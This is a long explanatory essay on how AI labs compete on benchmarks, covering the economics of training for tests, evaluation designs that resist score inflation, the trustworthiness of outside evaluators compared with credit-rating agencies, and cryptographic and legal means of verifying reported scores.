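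If neither lab trains, A gets 100 and B gets 60. B can get 82 by training for 18 steps. That pushes A down to 60, but A can retake the lead with a single step and get 99. B then needs 19 steps, A needs two, and so on. Once A has reached 22 steps, B would need 40, which would leave it with 60, the same as it gets without training. B therefore stops training. A no longer needs its 22 steps, so it stops as well, and 18 steps are again enough for B to overtake.

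In the paper's game, the labs choose once, at the same time, so this sequence only shows that for every pair of choices, one lab would have done better by choosing differently. Real labs choose again with each release.

If second place paid 90, first place would be worth only 10 more. B would not spend 18 to get it, neither lab would train, and the ranking would be correct.

### Which conclusions survive more realistic assumptions?

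The proof covers only fixed choices. If the labs choose at random, the example does have a stable outcome. Each lab skips training 45% of the time. Otherwise, A trains for between 0 and 22 steps and B for between 18 and 40, with every amount in the range equally likely. If B trains for b steps in its range, its chance of coming first is b/40, so it expects to gain b, which equals what the training costs. If A trains for a steps in its range, its chance is (a + 18)/40, so after costs it expects to keep 18 of the 40 at stake, whatever a is. Neither lab can do better by changing its plan.

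Together, the labs spend an average of 22, more than half of what they are competing for. The weaker lab comes first 40% of the time, so the ranking is no longer reliable. The stronger lab bears the whole loss, averaging 78 instead of the 100 it would have had if nobody trained, while the weaker lab gets 60 either way.

The same calculation shows what happens when the models are closer together or further apart.

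| Extra steps the weaker lab needs to overtake | Average spending by both labs | Chance that the weaker lab comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 49% |
| 18 | 22 | 40% |
| 30 | 10 | 22% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% |

Close competitors waste the most, and the leading AI labs have close scores on many tests, including DeepSWE. The weaker lab does better if it prepares more efficiently. In the 18-step example, B would come first 75% of the time if each step cost B half as much as it cost A.

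Labs don't know exactly how good their rivals' unreleased models are, or how much their rivals want to win. This uncertainty can lead labs to settle on stable amounts of training, though they still compete. Suppose two labs have equally good models, and each knows what first place is worth to itself, v, but knows only that the rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. If each lab trains for v²/160 steps, neither can gain by training for more or fewer. A lab that values first place at 40 trains for 10 steps, and one that values it at 80 trains for 40. Together, the two labs train for about 27 steps on average.

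Luck can remove labs' incentive to train for a benchmark. The paper treats scores as exact, or as averages over many runs, but labs are ranked on the scores they actually get. Suppose chance typically moves the gap between A's and B's scores by as much as 50 training steps would. An extra step then raises a lab's chance of winning by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is worth 0.32 and costs 1, so neither lab trains. B still comes first 36% of the time, by luck alone. A noisy ranking can therefore be almost as unreliable as one distorted by heavy preparation, but it costs the labs less.

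The experiments behind the 18-step figure used five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and treated size as a stand-in for capability. The paper's assumptions about training held on most of its nine tests. But on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, no amount of extra training let a smaller model catch a larger one, so its developer would have had no reason to try. Chen and colleagues reply that real competitors are closer in capability than models of such different sizes. That is probably true of the leading labs, but moving GPT-6.2 Astra past Claude Fable 5.2 on a given test could take far more or far fewer than 144 practice questions.

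So the claim that the race can never settle depends heavily on the game's assumptions. The claim that close competitors can spend much of the prize's value on preparation depends less on them, though it also fails if luck matters enough.

### Improving the wrong things

Preparing for a benchmark can improve a model and still steer research away from what users need most. Suppose a benchmark gives 70% of its weight to coding and 30% to clear communication, while users care 40% about coding and 60% about communication. A lab has enough money to improve one of these skills by 10 points. Improving coding would raise the model's score by 7 points and its value to users by 4, while improving communication would raise its score by 3 and its value to users by 6. If the lab chooses the higher score, it works on coding, and users gain 2 points less than they would have from better communication.

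In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of this kind with six labs, 51 groups of customers, four types of funder, a regulator and news media. AI models played the labs, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules governed them in others. Each month for 40 months, the labs divided their budgets between research, safety and product work. They could see published scores but had to learn from their results exactly how much each test rewarded each skill.

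The simulation's 13 benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than its customers do. They give too little weight to communication early in a run and to safety later, when organizations make up more of the market. Labs that follow the scores therefore develop a different mix of skills from the one customers need. Funders make this worse by sending money to the labs with high scores.

Keeping test questions secret didn't reliably fix the problem. When AI models made the decisions, secrecy brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but moved them further apart on the other three. One of those three was a clinical reasoning test that mainly measured medical knowledge. Its secret version weighted knowledge somewhat less and general reasoning more, and the labs had put more work into general reasoning. Scores went up, although the labs' models were no more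 useful to clinicians.

The labs' uneven skills developed during the runs. When Dave and colleagues repeated the scoring with the labs' starting skills, they got the direction of the change wrong on three of the 13 benchmarks, but with the final skills they got it right on all 13. However, the researchers chose the test weights and customer needs, and they say the simulation doesn't predict any real market. It shows how a mismatch would spread through the market, but it can't show that real labs work too much on coding.

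There is some evidence that labs don't spend too much on raising scores. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a July 2026 article by 许, reports an estimate by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis that coding brings in more than 70% of the leading labs' revenue from selling API access to their models. If customers are paying mainly for coding, it may be sensible for labs to be guided by tests that emphasize it. Revenue is an imperfect guide, though, because people who don't find today's models useful aren't paying for them.

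A test maker could reduce misdirected effort by changing how much each question counts. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party sets the rewards and another decides where to put its effort. They note that researchers have studied weighting far less than contamination or saturation.

### What do labs spend?

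The clearest figures are for training environments, practice versions of software or coding projects in which a model learns by trial and error. Palazzolo reports in *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* that labs pay startups to build copies of popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel. Investors valued one of these startups, Fleet, at $750 million.

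SemiAnalysis reports that a copied website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds for ChatGPT Agent. At that price, three hundred would cost about $6 million. Coding tasks can be more expensive for their size. 许 reports that a single high-quality software engineering task now sells for more than $10,000, so a thousand would cost more than $10 million.

Estimates of spending on training environments differ widely. Barber and Denain, in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. The venture capital firm Wing, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, put Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic's spending under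 $500 million. The estimates may differ partly because Anthropic had only discussed the larger sum and Wing looked at only two kinds of environment.

Broader estimates of data spending are larger, but they don't separate training environments from other data, let alone isolate data that prepares a model for a test. The SemiAnalysis analysts expected the major labs' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

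Running the tests is cheap by comparison. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs cost no more than $26,000 each. Running all of FrontierCode three times with Claude Fable 5.2 at Max effort would cost about $17,700. Long tasks are more expensive. A single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a programming test, took an AI model 19 days and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A lab may run each test many times before a launch, but if it overspends on scores, most of the excess probably goes to training.

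Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A billion dollars a year for training environments would be about 2.5% of that spending, annualized. That excludes the cost of the computing power a lab uses to train models in the environments, which could add a lot. Still, misdirected research may be a bigger problem than wasted purchases, because scores can influence how a lab spends the rest of its budget.

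None of these figures measures how much labs spend only to raise scores. Training a model on a copy of Salesforce may improve its score on an office-work benchmark, and will probably also make it more useful to companies that run Salesforce. SemiAnalysis describes the copied websites as a way to make agents reliable for customers. It adds that labs buy the copies once, reuse them for later models and feed records of old practice runs back into training. This suggests that labs are investing in the product as well as the score.

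### The case for the competition

Competition on shared tests has driven much of the progress in AI. Chen and colleagues call benchmarks the key driver of progress in machine learning, and credit the ImageNet challenge with speeding up the adoption of deep learning. A shared test lets an unknown team prove that its method works, and rivals can then copy the method. Because the winning team gets only part of the benefit, teams might do too little research without a prize for winning.

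Money spent on winning a benchmark does more for the whole field when the winner publishes its method. ImageNet teams generally did, so others could learn from their work. The leading labs now keep most of their training methods secret. Rivals may still learn from a record score that such a result is possible, but they have to spend their own money to work out how to achieve it.

Effort on a good test can also build useful skill, as it seems to have done for the Brazilian students. In the two-lab example, the average spending of 22 is a complete loss only if training for the test does nothing to improve the product. If each step also made the product worth 0.25 more to users, the loss would be 16.5. At 1 per step there would be no loss, and above 1 the race would bring a net benefit. Boleslavsky and Cotton's schools, which compete to teach better, may be in such a race.

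How much a lab gains by training for a test depends mainly on the test. Training for SWE-bench seems to help little with other coding. Practicing for MirrorCode might carry over better, because a model that can work on a program for 19 days without help has learned something that is hard to fake with tricks for one test format. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI argue in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that saturation is less alarming than it seems, and discuss how AI can speed up the making of new tests. If better tests quickly replace saturated ones, labs have less time to benefit from tricks that work on only one test.

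But if good tests remain as scarce as Esposito and Zhang expect, labs will put more of their effort into preparing for weak ones, which helps users least.

### How could anyone measure the waste?

A lab could train two identical copies of a model, give only one of them extra training for a benchmark, then compare them on the benchmark and on customers' work. Suppose the extra training cost $50 million and raised the benchmark score by 10 points, but improved results on customers' work by only 2 points, worth $15 million to the customers. The waste would be $35 million. To detect misdirected research as well, the lab would need a third copy, with $50 million spent on training it directly for customers' work.

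Outsiders could estimate what a higher rank is worth by comparing equally good models on Arena, where chance often decides which comes first. If the lucky models then attract more paying users, the difference is the value of the rank itself. OpenRouter's traffic could supply some of the data, though researchers would have to account for differences in price and release date. If first place brought few extra customers, labs would have little reason to race for it, at least on Arena.

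It is harder to estimate how much effort a lab needs to overtake a rival, because outsiders can't freely train the leading labs' models. But they can repeat the Winogrande experiment with larger open-weight models from competing developers, to test whether 144 practice questions are still enough for one model to overtake another.

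## Can a test be designed so that preparing for it does not pay?

If 144 practice questions are enough to overtake a rival, an evaluator can make them almost worthless by giving every model thousands of practice questions before the test. This is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same task-specific training and only then scores it. Other designs accept that labs will prepare and try to make them prepare for something useful, by hiding which tasks will count or by changing how much each question is worth. (The self-ranking rule for arenas deals only with labs that enter extra copies of a model.)

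### Training every model first

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed shared training as a way to correct comparisons between existing models. Chen and colleagues ask what labs would do if an evaluator announced it in advance. Their answer depends on practice having diminishing returns. After adjusting for each model's lowest and highest possible scores, they fit a curve in which

log-odds of a correct answer = α + β × log(1 + shared steps + the lab's own steps).

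Here α is the model's starting level and β is how much it gains from training. Suppose two models have the same β, and without shared training the weaker one needs 18 steps to catch up. Those steps multiply the quantity in brackets by 19. After 3,000 shared steps, the weaker model still has to multiply it by 19, which now takes about 54,000 more steps (18 × 3,001).

Chen and colleagues' estimate is higher. They calculate that on Winogrande, the pronoun test, a lab would need at least 384,668 more steps after 3,000 shared training steps to change the ranking of any of their five models, compared with 18 without the shared training. In their curves, stronger models gain more from each step, so shared training also widens the stronger models' lead.

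An evaluator might need far less shared training than that. In the two-lab race, first place was worth 40 training steps more than second. By the simple formula, three shared steps would raise the number of steps needed to overtake from 18 to 72. That is more than the gain from overtaking, so neither lab would train. Chen and colleagues estimate that about four shared steps would be enough even if first place were worth 1,000 steps more than second.

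The figure of 384,668 steps is an extrapolation, since no training run lasted longer than 3,000 steps. It may also deter labs less than it seems to. At eight examples a step, a lab would need about 3.1 million practice examples. Haupt and colleagues estimate that an AI-written math exercise costs about $0.0002, so the full set would cost about $600. Training a leading model on them would cost much more, but a lab with tens of millions of dollars at stake might still pay for it if the extra practice kept raising its score.

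Zhang et al. tested whether benchmarks rank models more consistently when every model gets the same preparation. They took 61 open models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and trained each one separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently before the training and 12% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

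Agreement between benchmarks does not prove that they measure capability. After shared training, for instance, they might all measure how quickly a model adapts to new examples. A result in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) suggests that they measure more than that. Base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before the training also tended to rank higher after it (τ = 0.78). The relationship was weaker (τ = 0.51) for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions.

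The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs were easy to rank. The leading labs' models are much closer to each other. No labs were competing in these experiments, so the prediction that labs would stop preparing still rests on theory.

### Can it work for closed models and agents?

Shared training takes much longer than the test itself, even for a small open model. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that preparing a model for a 19-minute math test took about 10 hours, so the whole procedure took 32 times as long as the test alone. Scores also depend on the choice of practice data. When they trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its score on another math test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

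Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs only one solved example. The model first practices on that example to learn what an answer should look like. It then answers each test question 32 times and receives a reward for matching its most common answer, so the evaluator doesn't need an answer key for this step. The procedure used 6.6 times the resources of the test alone, and choosing a different example changed the score by less than a point.

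The method also changed which models looked good. In published results, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training had beaten the original by an average of 27 points. Most of that lead disappeared after every version went through the same procedure. One version, trained on a stronger model's outputs, stayed ahead, so the procedure doesn't make all models equal.

Rewarding the most common answer doesn't suit coding tasks, because agreement among a model's programs is a poor sign that they work. Wang and Heckel leave agents to future work. Evaluators could in principle apply ordinary tune-before-test to agents, but they would need a large supply of realistic practice tasks, which are expensive.

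Closed models are even harder to test this way, because outsiders don't have the parameters that training changes. A lab could run the training itself or let the evaluator do it through an online service, but outsiders would then have to trust the lab to train its model the same way as the others. All the experiments above used open models.

Even when tune-before-test works, some readers need a different ranking. Zhang points out that ordinary scores show which model works best as it is, while scores after shared training show which one adapts best to new data. A company that plans to use a model as the lab sells it needs the ordinary scores. Shared training also doesn't erase test answers that a model has already memorized.

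### Hiding which tasks will count

An evaluator who can't train the models can still control what labs know about the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues begin *Strategic Evaluation* by noting that no fixed, published test can reward what it leaves out.

Suppose users care equally about coding, writing, translation and medical advice, but the evaluator can test only coding and writing. A lab has 100 units of effort, and putting x units into a skill gives its model a score of 10√x on that skill. If the lab knows what the test covers, it puts 50 units into coding and 50 into writing. Its model then scores 71 on the test but averages only 35 across the four skills.

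Now suppose the evaluator says only that it will draw a task at random from a private collection. If the lab thinks all four skills are equally likely to come up, it spends 25 units on each. Its test score falls to 50, but its average across the four skills rises from 35 to 50. Translation and medical advice improve even though the evaluator can't test either, because the lab doesn't know what the collection contains.

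This works only if the lab's guess about the test is close to what users need. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to users is at most

4B × TV,

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the lab's guess is from users' needs. It is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common. A lab that correctly guesses that only coding and writing will count has a distance of 0.5. Its loss can't exceed B anyway, so at that distance the guarantee is empty.

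To broaden the lab's effort, the evaluator therefore has to leave it unsure about the kinds of task on the test as well as the individual questions.

That uncertainty wears off as labs see more of the test. Truong and colleagues assume that the lab starts with an accurate picture of users' needs, then sees the tasks after each round and shifts its effort toward what the evaluator tends to test. The loss to users is then at most

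4B × m / (m + |F|),

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and |F| is the number of tasks that matter to users. With 1,000 such tasks and 10 revealed each round, the bound reaches 9% of its 4B ceiling after 10 rounds and half of it after 100. Because the actual loss can't exceed B, the bound is useful only for the first 33 rounds. At round 10, it guarantees that the loss is no more than 36% of B.

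Using fewer tasks in each round reveals the tasks more slowly but makes scores noisier. If a model passes half of its tasks, a score based on 10 tasks has a standard error of about 16 points, and one based on 100 has a standard error of 5 points. An evaluator willing to reveal 100 tasks can therefore run ten noisy rounds or one fairly precise round.

The paper offers a rule of thumb for choosing the number of tasks. If a model passes half of 1,000 possible tasks and the evaluator revises a tenth of its task mix each round, the rule gives about five tasks a round, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. Such a test might guide labs' effort well, but it couldn't rank close competitors.

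New questions of the same kinds don't solve the problem, because the lab already knows which kinds to expect. The evaluator also has to find the skills it has neglected, perhaps from users' complaints, and add tasks that test them. If it shifts a tenth of the test toward users' needs each round, about 35% of the original bias remains after 10 rounds (0.9¹⁰), plus some error from inaccurate corrections.

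Truong and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Without corrections, the loss to users kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks each round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. But real evaluators may find it hard to keep up. HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. A hidden test is also harder for outsiders to audit, so people who read its scores have to trust whoever holds the questions.

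### Changing what each question is worth

Most benchmarks count every question equally. Haupt and colleagues calculate what each question should count for if labs will aim their training at the total. For a single question, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs).

Here w is the value to society of better performance on the question, x is how far effort improves that performance, s is the noise in the result, and r is how much the lab dislikes risk.

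Suppose two questions are equally valuable (w = 1), separate kinds of training raise their scores, and r is 1. The first question's score is easy to raise and has little noise (x = 3, s = 1), so its weight is 0.75. The second's is hard to raise and noisy (x = 1, s = 3), so its weight is 0.25. Noise lowers a question's weight because a cautious lab needs a larger expected reward to invest in a result that depends heavily on luck. Without noise, each question would count in proportion to its social value, however hard its score was to raise. The full formula also allows for training that raises several scores at once.

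Competition can reverse the effect of noise. In an extension of the model, two equally good labs compete for a prize, and customers use only the winner's model. The formula has the same form, but r now depends on the size of the prize and becomes negative if the prize is large enough compared with the value of better performance. If r is −0.2 and two questions are equally valuable and equally easy to improve (x = 1), a question with a noise of 3 should count twice as much as one with a noise of 1. A large prize makes labs spend too much, and giving noisier questions more weight counters this because labs have less reason to train for questions that luck largely decides.

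This could make the race less wasteful, but it would also make the ranking a worse guide to which lab is ahead. The formula is designed to get the most value out of labs' effort and doesn't account for how well the ranking helps readers decide which model to buy.

The formula also counts any improvement on a question as useful. If a narrow trick makes scores on a question easy to improve, the formula gives that question more weight. An evaluator could correct for this by giving such questions a low social value, but would have to know how well gains on each question carry over to real work.

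Haupt and colleagues audited several standard multiple-choice tests and estimated value differently, using a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. By that measure, each of the 52 math questions they compared was less valuable than at least one general-knowledge question. A survey of scientists might well give a different result, so choosing the weights also means deciding whose needs count.

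The audit also estimated the cheapest way to improve performance on each question. For half of the questions it was training on solved examples, and for another 35% it was reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. More general training on text was cheapest for only 14%, and those questions typically cost 29 times as much to improve on as the ones where solved examples were cheapest. If all questions count equally, labs have good reason to buy practice examples and neglect general training.

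These estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and many are very uncertain. One question about dog tricks ranked as the 1,489th easiest to improve, but its true rank could plausibly be anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd. The paper doesn't calculate a final set of weights for any benchmark.

### How have refreshed tests done in practice?

LiveBench, a public benchmark, replaces tasks every month and draws on recent sources so that models are unlikely to have seen the answers. Truong and colleagues' argument implies that this should work well against memorized answers but less well against practice, because labs can still learn what kinds of task to expect.

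Scores on new questions can become inflated quickly. The AIME mathematics competition has new problems every year, and when researchers altered them, models' scores fell about half as much on the 2025 set as on the 2024 set, so the newer set was less inflated but not free of inflation. Only six months after DeepSWE's release, two Chinese models also did worse on altered versions of its coding tasks, though the altered tasks may have been somewhat harder.

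New versions of ARC-AGI have changed the kind of task as well as the questions. On the games in the third version, GPT-6 Astra scored clearly higher than its predecessor with the standard harness. With OpenAI's own harness, Astra scored close to the maximum, so a better model run that way could score only slightly higher.

Replacing a test's questions makes its scores harder to compare over time, because a June set may be easier than a March set. Rerunning older models on the new questions solves this but makes each update more expensive.

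### How do the designs compare?

| Design | Inflation it reduces | Main cost | Trust it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune-before-test | Unequal practice on the task | Training every model, at 6.6 to 32 times the cost of the test alone in one experiment | That the practice data are fair, and that labs with closed models give them the same training |
| Hidden random tasks | Memorized answers, and narrow practice for as long as labs can't guess the kinds of task | Noisy scores and a constant supply of new tasks | That whoever holds the tasks keeps them secret and scores fairly |
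| Question weights | Practice on questions of little value, but not memorized answers | Measuring value, improvability and noise for every question | That the chosen values reflect what users need |
| Refreshed questions | Memorized answers | Writing new questions and rerunning older models | That new questions are as sound and as difficult as the old ones |

An evaluator could combine several of these designs by retiring a hidden set of questions each month, training every open model on the retired set, and then testing the models on a new one. The retired questions would supply the practice data that tune-before-test often lacks. Labs would also gain less from studying old questions in private, since every model would get the same practice on them. For closed models, the evaluator could publish the retired questions so that every lab could practice on them, but it couldn't tell how much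 practice each model had received.

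## Who can check a lab's score, and can the checker be trusted?

Anyone who can buy access to a model can test it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. When o3 went on sale the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. Epoch thought OpenAI might have allowed more computing time or used a different subset of the problems, and the model on sale differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. OpenAI hadn't made up its number, but customers could buy only the version that Epoch tested, so the lower score was more useful to them.

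### Who are the outside evaluators?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit funded by grants and commissioned research, including work that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid for. It mostly tests models that are already on sale and puts the results in a public archive, where others can reuse them. Epoch AI's own *Have AI capabilities accelerated* draws on that archive and on METR's published results.

METR, also a nonprofit, has said that it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though labs have given it free access to models and computing credits. When METR tests public models, it publishes its methods, results and robustness checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes all three. Deeper access can come with limits on what an evaluator may publish. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes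 a policy advocate's guess about what the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains.

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking, and some of its customers are AI companies. Its founders told the Latent Space podcast that nobody can pay to appear in the public rankings. They also said they test through accounts that don't carry the firm's name, so that a lab can't give them a better model than its customers get.

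Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart. Labs have let both institutes test some models before release, but the agreements are voluntary, and a lab could decline to renew them. The institutes publish only part of what they find.

### The lesson of credit ratings

A company that sells bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that this can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, because the company can ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the best.

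Say a bond deserves a rating of 70 out of 100, and three agencies each rate it with an error equally likely to be high or low. The company publishes only the highest rating. If the typical error is 2 points, that rating averages about 72. For a complicated bond with a typical error of 10 points, it averages about 78, and with five agencies it averages about 82. More competition between honest agencies therefore inflates the published ratings. Investors can correct for this if they know how many agencies the company asked, but they usually don't.

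Agencies can also inflate ratings on purpose. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro study an agency that is paid only if the company likes the rating enough to buy it. If the fee is $1 million and being caught inflating a rating would lose the agency $20 million of future business, inflating pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 5%. That chance is lowest in a boom, when few bonds default. Agencies are also more tempted to inflate when more investors take ratings at face value.

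Evidence from credit ratings supports the worry about who pays the checker. Moody's began charging the companies it rated a few years before its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while S&P still charged investors. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging the companies in 1974. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

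Shopping doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The agencies also apparently matched each other's leniency to keep their customers. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that complex debt securities with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one. If shopping were the whole problem, the securities with two top ratings should have been safer.

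AI labs choose which outside results to quote in a launch announcement, so they can pick favorable scores without paying anyone. But a lab can't suppress a result that an evaluator gets from a model on public sale and publishes without asking. Pressure to please labs is strongest on evaluators that also sell them services, as Arena, Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan do. Any of the three could keep a customer happy without inflating a score, by choosing tests that suit the customer or delaying a bad result.

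METR and the government institutes don't need the labs' money, but they rely on the labs for access to unreleased models. An evaluator that embarrasses a lab might find the next model harder to get.

Skreta and Veldkamp considered making investors pay for ratings. That removes the bias, but too few investors may pay if others can learn the rating for free. Independent AI evaluators have the same difficulty, and their work is demanding. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) argues that making meaningful tests for the best models is harder than raising scores, which is expensive but well understood.

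### Should the questions be secret?

Publishing a test's questions risks contamination, but keeping them secret means that readers have to trust the evaluator. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes a compromise in which the evaluator keeps a benchmark's content (its questions and answer key) secret but publishes its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does).

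One proposed model for testing AI is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps its current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition systems in a similar way. It keeps the test images secret, lets any company enter, publishes detailed results and sells no face recognition system of its own.

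Stanford's HELM publishes nearly all of its prompts, model outputs and scoring code, so outsiders can repeat its results, but this also lets labs train on the questions. Scale AI writes the questions for its SEAL rankings and keeps them secret. However, the company also sells training data to AI developers. If that data resembles the test, its clients may do better on SEAL even if no one leaks a question.

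It is harder to keep questions secret when testing AI models than when testing students. A student can memorize only a few SAT questions, but an evaluator testing a closed model has to send every question to the lab's servers, where the lab could record it. To address this, SEAL bars models that may already have been exposed to its questions. Testing every model from a lab that releases several a year would therefore require a steady supply of new questions.

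The compromise also leaves errors in the secret part of a test. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and 42% of them turned out to have errors. A fuller account of the test's purpose would not have exposed a wrong answer. To find such errors, someone independent has to see the questions, or the evaluator has to publish the questions after retiring them.

The paper is also unclear about whether evaluators should disclose their scoring rules. In one place it recommends publishing scoring methods, but in another it recommends hiding the formula that turns results into a ranking, because labs can train for it. Hiding the formula would probably do more harm than good. Hays and colleagues could measure the benefit of entering extra copies of a model on Arena only because they knew how Arena calculates its ratings.

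### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks. Whoever publishes a score should say how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed. They should also disclose any requirements that the grading code checks but the task doesn't mention, what they did to limit leaks, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should also report a separate score for that part.

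Scoring only the sound tasks in a test can change which model ranks higher. Suppose 82 of a test's 500 tasks are faulty. Model A passes 400 tasks, including 10 faulty ones that it could pass only by having memorized the original fix. Model B passes 395 tasks, none of them faulty. Model A leads 80% to 79% on the full test, but Model B leads 94.5% to 93.3% on the 418 sound tasks.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for labs' internal tests. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on the Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It didn't describe what the test contained or how anyone had checked it, and it gave no score for another lab's model. An audit trail would at least let readers see what kind of evidence the score is.

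The rule wouldn't stop a lab from lying, since the lab writes the record itself. A careless or lucky lab could publish a document very similar to an honest lab's. The rule would help most if outsiders could check the claims against the individual tasks, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench tests.

### Can a lab prove its score?

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. The simplest tool is a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that a lab computes from its model's parameters and a secret random number, then publishes before the test. Changing any parameter would change the fingerprint, so the lab can't swap in another model later without being caught. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint. An evaluator can commit to its secret questions in the same way, which prevents it from changing them to favor one lab.

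*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a lab can prove that its committed model earned its score, which a commitment alone doesn't show. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it, in this case the model's parameters. The lab runs the committed model on each question and produces a proof that those parameters gave that answer. It then combines the proofs into a certificate for the total score, which anyone can check.

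These proofs take far more computing than the test itself. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving one pass for each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would take about 50 hours. Proofs for the leading models would take longer, because those models are probably much larger, and they write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The certificates of South and colleagues also assume that the questions are public, so they work best for the tests that are most likely to have leaked into training data.

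Secure hardware is much faster and can keep both the lab's model and the auditor's questions secret. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read, then sign a statement identifying which program ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a system in which the lab loads its encrypted model into such an area, the auditor loads its encrypted questions, and only the score comes out. The researchers built a working version with Meta's Llama 3.1. A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues found that the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

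However, readers then have to trust the chips. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine. A lab has that access when it tests its model in its own data center, so the test should run somewhere else.

Both methods can prove that a particular model got a particular score on particular questions, but not that the lab didn't prepare for the test. If a lab trains its model on ten thousand tasks in the style of FrontierCode, it can still produce a valid proof of the inflated score. A lab can also test 27 variants and publish a proof only for the best one, unless it has to announce every test in advance.

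*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests ways for a lab to prove to an inspector what data it trained on, using records saved during training. Such a proof might expose test answers that leaked into the training data. But it can't show which of the remaining data were practice for the test and which were ordinary training, so the inspector would still have to decide.

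### What happens to a lab that lies?

US securities law can punish false scores. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it would matter to a reasonable investor, the company knew it was false or was reckless, and the investors lost money because of it. If the statement was in the documents for a share offering, they generally don't have to prove that the company knew. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Rivals such as Google and Meta have faced these rules for years, and the ban on fraud also covers private companies that sell shares.

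Publishing a specific score is legally riskier for a company than boasting. Courts usually treat a phrase like "the world's most advanced models" as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on, while a claim that a model scored 49.1% is either true or false.

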